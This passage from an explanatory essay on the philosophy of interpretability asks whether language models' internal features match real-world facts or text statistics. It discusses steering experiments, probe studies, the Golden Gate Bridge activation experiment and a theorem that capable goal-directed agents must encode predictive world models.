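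Like outdated reference answers, ratings can be wrong, but Williams's position doesn't depend entirely on ratings. Even a model whose only task is to predict text might use facts about the world. For instance, to continue a story in which a character is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. An experiment on models' internal workings could show whether any model does this.

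Williams proposes an experiment that adjusts a model's activity in two ways. A country's name does not always appear most often with its capital in text. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift the activity in one layer so that its relations fit the real capitals more closely, and in a separate run shift it to fit the statistics of text more closely. If the model exploits the match with the world, the first change should improve its performance more than the second, and weakening the match with the world should do more harm than weakening the match with the statistics. Performance means how much probability the model gives to the words that actually come next if it was trained only on text, or how many of its answers are true if it was also trained to give true answers.

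Chen and colleagues took a step toward this in 2023. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two small models, then pushed the models' activity toward or away from the values the probes implied for a city's real location. Pushing it away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country a city was in. Pushing it closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best. Williams notes that both models had trained only on text, so the researchers should have scored the answers on probability rather than truth. They also didn't try adjusting the activity toward the statistics of text instead, so the result doesn't show whether the models were using a match with real locations or a match with those statistics.

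Even the full experiment would not settle the question, because the number of times two names appear near each other is a crude statistic. A defender of the inherited match can choose a better one, such as which city's name most often follows "the capital of Australia is". This statistic agrees with the real capital almost everywhere. As with Westbrook, the experiment would distinguish the statistic from the fact only in cases where most writers are wrong.

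The word "feature" has made it harder to separate which patterns a model uses from what those patterns are about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a feature, to a first approximation, as a correspondence between something inside a model and an external condition, where the model uses that correspondence to carry out a task. But they observe that researchers use the word both for vehicles, such as a pattern of activity, and for contents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They consider it an open question whether language models represent real things or only the way words are distributed.

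Yetman describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in which researchers found a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal strength. The model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even claimed to be the bridge. This satisfies the first of Iwan Williams's requirements, because the model's processing clearly responds to the pattern. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because bringing up the bridge where it isn't relevant is not a success. To meet that requirement, researchers would have to show that the model answers questions about the bridge correctly because the pattern matches facts about it.

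Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct list of a model's features. A common method for finding features produces longer or shorter lists depending on its settings, which many researchers regard as a fault to fix. Williams and colleagues think that different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes, just as biologists may study cells or whole organs. Egan could welcome this, since she holds that the contents we assign depend on what we want to explain. But choosing a list means choosing which vehicles to study. Once researchers have picked a pattern, whether changing it makes the model's answers about the bridge worse is a matter of fact.

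### What an agent has to encode to reach many goals

The experiments start from a particular network and look for a match between its internal states and the world. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind started instead from successful behavior. They proved that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have a predictive model of its environment, by which they mean that its choices contain enough information to work out how likely each action is to lead to each result.

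They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. What happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best agent's.

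Suppose pressing a lever produces a food pellet with probability p, and we want to find p by watching the agent. Before pressing the lever 100 times, the agent must either ring a bell, in which case it reaches its goal only if the presses give more than k pellets, or flash a light, in which case it reaches its goal only if they give k or fewer. When p is 0.7, the best agent rings the bell for every k up to 69 and flashes the light from 70 on, so we can estimate p from the k at which it switches. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because a bad choice would lower its chance of success too far.

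Each press takes up two steps of the goal, and the opening choice takes one, so 100 presses require n = 201. The theorem states that our estimate of p will satisfy

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.7, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. If the agent can handle goals ten times as long, the limit falls to about 0.015. The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. If one lever gives a pellet 70% of the time and another 20% of the time, an agent that wants a pellet now only has to know which lever is better, so we can't infer anything more from its choice.

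The theorem is hard to apply to a language model because the world changes and the model sees only text. It also requires success at every goal up to a given length, which is much more than answering most questions correctly. The taxi network shows that a system can do well on the cases its makers had in mind and fail on others, such as routes affected by a closed street.

For an agent that does meet the conditions, the theorem supports the claim that reliable success depends on a match with the world. But it doesn't settle how to classify the agent's internal states, because it is only about the agent's choices. We find the probabilities by offering the agent goals and watching what it does. An enormous look-up table that listed a good action for every state and goal would also satisfy the theorem, although it might have no separate state for the lever.

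The theorem also does not determine what the probabilities are about. Suppose an identical agent lives in another laboratory, where the lever produces plastic beads that send exactly the same signals to its sensors. The two agents make the same choices, and an observer in either laboratory would work out that p is 0.7. A defender of broad content can accept the proof and say that one agent's states are about pellets and the other's are about beads. Egan can also accept it and say that both agents encode the number 0.7 and that the difference lies in what the lever produces.
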